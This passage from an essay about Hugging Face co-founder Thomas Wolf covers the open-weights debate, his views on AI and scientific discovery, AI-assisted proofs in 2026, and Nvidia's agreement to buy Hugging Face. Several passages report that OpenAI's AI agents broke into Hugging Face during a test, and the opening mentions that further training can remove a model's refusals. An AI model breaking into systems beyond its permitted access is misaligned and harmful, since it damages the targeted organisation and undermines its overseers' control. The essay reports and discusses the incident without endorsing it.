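The main objection concerns misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, Perrigo notes, they are almost impossible to take back. The concern grew after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Those models were closed, so the break-in doesn't itself show that open weights are dangerous, but people worried that open models might be able to do the same within months.

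This objection and Wolf's point about BERT both rest on the fact that nobody can take an openly released model away from its users, whether it is useful or dangerous. Wolf didn't discuss misuse with Sequoia Capital. When an interviewer asked whether Western companies hesitate to use Chinese models, he said that people worry about all models behaving strangely, and that it is "really hard" to guarantee good behaviour. In his own work, BLOOM's licence comes closest to answering the objection, but it only restrains people who comply with it.

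Delangue has argued the point more directly. His company used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, which supports his view that defenders need open models as well. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the American government not to ban them, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Nvidia's Hugging Face Deal Highlights the Dangers of Open-Weight Models*, Mallaby and Patterson ask whether people should worry more about AI safety or about an AI oligopoly. An oligopoly is a real danger, but a released model still can't be recalled. That objection matters most for the few strongest models and barely applies to small ones like BERT or SmolLM3, for which most of Wolf's reasons for openness hold just as well.

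### "The Einstein AI model"

Wolf's other public argument is with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about science. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, as quoted by CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site. Wolf writes that the essay amazed him at first but looked like wishful thinking when he reread it a few days later. In his March 2025 reply, he treats the prediction as a forecast for all of science, although Amodei's claim was about biology and medicine.

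Wolf wrote that if current trends continued, the world would get "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been a very good student and then a disappointed doctoral student, and he rejects the common idea that a genius is just a better student. Students answer questions that somebody else has already answered, whereas Copernicus and Einstein questioned what everyone around them believed. Wolf agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs of this kind account for most scientific progress. But developers measure their models with exams, and even the hardest exams consist of questions with known answers, so in his view they are building "very obedient students". Wolf wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data or ask a question that opens up new research. One such test would keep a recent discovery from a model and check whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits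 this is difficult, because models train on nearly everything people have written.

Some of his examples are weaker than they look, because good questions often come out of attempts to answer older ones. He writes that scientists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until 25 years later Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. But biologists found the DNA sequences in 1987 and didn't show their role in immunity until 2007, only five years before the gene-editing work. Einstein also started from an existing problem, since physicists had been struggling for years with measurements that showed no change in the speed of light.

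Wolf also explained why he thought models behave like this. "Models are just trying to predict the most likely thing", he said in an interview with Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, while a discovery is usually something unlikely. By then this was only partly true, because developers were also letting models try a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that reached the right answer, however unusual the route. Wolf could have made a stronger case by pointing out that such training needs an answer that a computer can check, and nobody has an automatic way to check whether a question is good.

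### The proofs of 2026

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which he extended to complex numbers. He guessed that, apart from the negative even numbers, ζ(s) is zero only at points whose real part is exactly ½. This would mean that the number of primes below x never strays much further than √x · log x from a simple smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of Amodei's company, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recounts. Within a few months, djbinder adds, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems.

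*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them on a single day in October. Of these, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. A result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

In a postscript to his essay, Wolf had predicted that AI would soon find at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and added that this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticizes people who reclassify each new achievement of AI as unimportant, calling this a "neverending shell game". This criticism doesn't fit Wolf well, because he set his standard 20 months before the Riemann proof and doesn't need to change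 it.

He was still wrong about how much solving problems matters. In June 2025 he told Nolan that once someone has asked a scientific question, "often the answer is quite obvious", but Riemann's question stood for 167 years. Later that summer Wolf compared AI proofs to his own success as a student, when he could always find a proof because he knew that one existed. Nobody had that assurance about the Riemann hypothesis or other open problems, so a system that solves dozens of them has done something no straight-A student can do.

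The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI can pose questions, because OpenAI's model was given a list of problems, while Riemann chose his own. Finding a long proof does require inventing smaller questions along the way, so solving and posing aren't entirely separate skills. But deciding what a whole field should study next is a different task, which these results didn't test.

The mathematician Terence Tao draws a similar distinction. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) says mathematics was so exposed to AI because computers can check proofs, no experiments are needed, and most of the literature is digital. AI does much worse where success depends on judgement or the physical world. He says solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable goals, and is a poor one now that proofs are plentiful. A month earlier, he had warned that good open problems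 were running out. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush to solve it with AI, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, goes further and imagines progress stalling even though AI is far better than people at mathematics, but he stresses that this is not a prediction. If either is right, good questions will become more valuable, as Wolf would expect, whether or not AI becomes able to produce them.

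Wolf attacked Amodei's forecast of an acceleration in biology, but the acceleration has come first in mathematics. Biology lacks most of the advantages on Tao's list because experiments on cells and trials in patients are slow, so the dispute between Wolf and Amodei is still open in that field.

Wolf's later statements in 2025 repeat the essay's argument with small additions. He told Sequoia Capital that models could multiply a researcher's predictions by up to a thousand, but that he was waiting for one to independently propose a way to travel faster than light. He also thought models would need stronger opinions, since good researchers disagree with many people. He made these statements before the proofs of 2026, so they don't show whether the proofs have changed his mind.

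## The agreement to sell Hugging Face to Nvidia

Nvidia designs the processors that run most large AI models. On 3 September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The price is almost certainly a joke. It is $100,000 times 129,303, the number for the hugging-face emoji in Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer a number.

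Nvidia gave more detail the same morning in a filing with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, about $11.9 billion is cash for Hugging Face's stockholders. The other $1 billion or so is equity to keep employees from leaving. When a television interviewer asked about this retention plan, Delangue declined to comment, but Huang had already said yes.

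Fortune (2026) ranks the deal as Nvidia's second largest, behind the roughly $20 billion it paid for the technology and staff of the chip start-up Groq. Nvidia can easily afford it. The price is about ten days of sales at the quarterly rate reported in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. It still listed the purchase as an agreement in its results of 17 November, and Hugging Face remains a separate company until the sale closes.

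In his announcement, Huang said the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies used it. The Hub had held 2.4 million models in January, so that number had grown by at least a quarter in eight months. These are the companies' own figures, and many of the models are slightly altered copies of others, but no other site for sharing models is nearly as large.

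### Why the founders sold

The founders had reportedly turned down a much smaller deal with Nvidia in 2025. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* cites a Financial Times report from January 2026 that Nvidia had offered to invest $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. That would have bought about 7 percent of the company. Forlini writes that it would also have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and that the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer, and he told reporters that coverage of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

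If the Financial Times was right, the founders refused to sell Nvidia 7 percent of the company because they wanted to stay independent, then agreed to sell it the whole company about a year later. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), the transcript of a joint interview, Delangue explained that over the summer the founders realised open-source AI had reached a turning point and Hugging Face needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". He said they went to see Huang and had a deal a few weeks later. Huang also said that Delangue came to him, and that he at first wished Hugging Face would remain independent.

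Wolf gave a more practical explanation, saying that the company had been considering whether to raise more money or join a partner that shared its principles, according to CEOInterviews.AI, a website that uses AI to summarise executives' interviews. The Hub's running costs make the need for money plausible. Wolf has said that the latest models take up terabytes and should be stored very close to the processors that run them. BLOOM, which seemed huge in 2022, takes up about a third of a terabyte. Hugging Face stores many such files for free, and Delangue wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years.

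But a company can raise money without selling itself, as Hugging Face had done several times. Delangue says it had also turned down many offers to buy it. This offer was hard to refuse because the cash for stockholders is about 70 percent more than the valuation the founders reportedly rejected in 2025. None of the founders has given the price as a reason for selling, but somebody probably brought it up, since early investors had waited up to ten years for a return.

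Huang also said there were other bidders, whom neither he nor Delangue would name, and that $12.9 billion was "what it took to close the deal". If the founders had already decided to sell, they were choosing between Nvidia and some other large company, and Nvidia had at least published hundreds of its own open models. Shortly before the talks, Huang had led the industry letter supporting open weights. Delangue cites that letter as evidence that the two companies wanted the same thing.

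Nvidia has commercial reasons to want open models to spread. Some of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips to buy fewer of Nvidia's. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies bring in only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. A hospital or car maker that runs an open model on its own machines needs processors and is unlikely to design them itself.

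Owning the Hub would also let Nvidia see which models and datasets were becoming popular "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news", Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told SiliconANGLE. Chips take years to design, so it helps to know early what programmers will want to run on them.

### The break-in of July 2026

The July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents also happened that summer. Hugging Face investigated it with an open-weight Chinese model because closed models refused to help.

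Wolf, like Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models, but he was at least as worried about how little outsiders know. He said the break-in showed how hard AI models are to monitor, and he called for more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He described the state of transparency as "really, really bad" because the public has to rely on what the big laboratories choose to report about themselves. He considered the mix of cybersecurity and safety "the defining topic" of 2026.

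The refusals support his point about defence. Hugging Face needed help quickly, and the companies with the best models had trained them to refuse requests that looked like hacking. But the makers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving known investigators a version with fewer restrictions. Wolf's complaint about transparency is harder to answer. Open weights wouldn't have solved that problem here, since Delangue says the attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released, and outsiders can't learn about that model by studying the ones on the Hub.

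### Wolf's future at Nvidia

Delangue told CNBC that all three founders and the whole team would join Nvidia and run the platform independently within it. According to CEOInterviews.AI, Wolf said the founders would stay for at least six years. The site paraphrases him, so it is unclear whether he was describing a contract or an intention. A six-year contract would be unusually long, since buyers more often require founders to stay for three or four years.

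Wolf also said Hugging Face would remain open, independent and "compute-agnostic", meaning it would work with any company's chips. He called Nvidia "amazingly aligned with us". His presence may reassure users who know his record, but after the sale he will be an employee. The founders could refuse Nvidia's money in 2025 because Nvidia didn't own the company, but once it does, they won't be able to block its decisions, only argue against them or resign.

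His robots will go to Nvidia too. In 2026 Hugging Face introduced MicroDuck, a $399 open-source robot that walks on two legs, talks and roller-skates. Wolf said the company had sold more than 10,000 of an earlier robot, presumably Reachy Mini, and that soon after the launch it was selling a MicroDuck roughly every four seconds. These sales are much better evidence of demand than he had in 2025, although many buyers may lose interest after a month. Nvidia sells processors for robots, so Wolf's wish to make robots cheap and common suits its business.

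### A chip maker as owner

Programmers who use chips from Nvidia's rivals, such as AMD and Google, also get their models from the Hub. After the sale, they will depend on their chip supplier's competitor. Eric Hartford, who made the Dolphin model, told Forlini that the Transformers library is "the gatekeeper for model releases", because a new model reaches most programmers through it. He thinks the library already leans towards Nvidia, but only because most people use Nvidia's chips. Once Nvidia owns the library, he expects its staff to have a reason to put rivals at a disadvantage, which he attributes to "the dynamics of ownership" rather than "a conspiracy theory".

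Nvidia could do this without banning anything. A model needs careful adjustment to run fast on a particular chip. Engineers could have each new model ready for Nvidia's chips on the day of its release and for AMD's a month later. Outsiders would struggle to prove bias, because a neutral company with limited staff would also start with the chips that most of its users have. The website could also rank Nvidia's own models higher in its search results.

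Huang's answer was a set of written promises. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks whether Nvidia keeps them, counts four:

| Promise | In the filing of 3 September? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face stays an open platform | Yes |
| People can upload and download the models and datasets they choose | Yes |
| The platform continues to support other chip makers | Yes |
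| Nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use the platform | No |

Inside the Suits attributes the last promise to Huang's personal X account, but he also made it in the announcement on Nvidia's blog, so it came from the company as well.

None of the four promises binds Nvidia as a contract with the Hub's users would. The three in the filing carry more legal weight, because a company that misleads investors in such a document can be liable to them. But a company can sincerely promise something and later change its mind, and the law on these filings protects Nvidia's shareholders, not people who run models on AMD's chips. The wording is also vague, since "support" for other chip makers could mean equal treatment or a version that barely works. The promise about hardware is the most specific, yet Nvidia could keep it exactly as worded and still make its own hardware the easiest choice.

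Huang, who had made the promises, resigned soon afterwards, in November, as Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. The finance chief, Colette Kress, has taken over while the board looks for a successor. The commitments in the filing are still the company's, but Huang had personally championed open models, and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) describes Nvidia's strategy as uncertain without him. Delangue responded by restating his own commitment to open source. Wolf had based part of his confidence on how well Huang's values matched those of Hugging Face, and the next chief executive may not share them.

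Regulators could turn some of the promises into legal obligations. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. The questions come alongside an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and France has its own antitrust investigation. The Justice Department could approve the sale, sue to block it, or agree to it on conditions that a court can enforce, such as a requirement that Hugging Face treat all chips equally, which would protect users far more than Huang's statements.

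The American investigation also covers some of Nvidia's earlier deals. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that one of them is the 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns work to the processors of supercomputers. Users worried about their access then too, and Nvidia promised to keep the software open. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia has offered larger supplies of its scarce chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment. If so, Hartford's argument would be stronger, because Nvidia would already have used one strong product to push another. Wallstreetcn notes that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

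Users also have some protection that doesn't depend on Nvidia or the regulators. Anyone can copy the Transformers library's code and develop it separately, and people who upload models can publish them elsewhere too. If Nvidia favoured its own chips too openly, wealthy rivals such as Google could fund an alternative. That gives Nvidia a reason for restraint, since people could leave a site it had spent $12.9 billion on. But moving 18 million people is much harder than moving one, since each uses the Hub partly because the others do. Nvidia could therefore favour its own products a little for a long time before many people left.

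Inside the Suits proposes testing, a year after the sale closes, whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms. The test would be fairer if someone measured how well such models run on the platform before Nvidia owns it.
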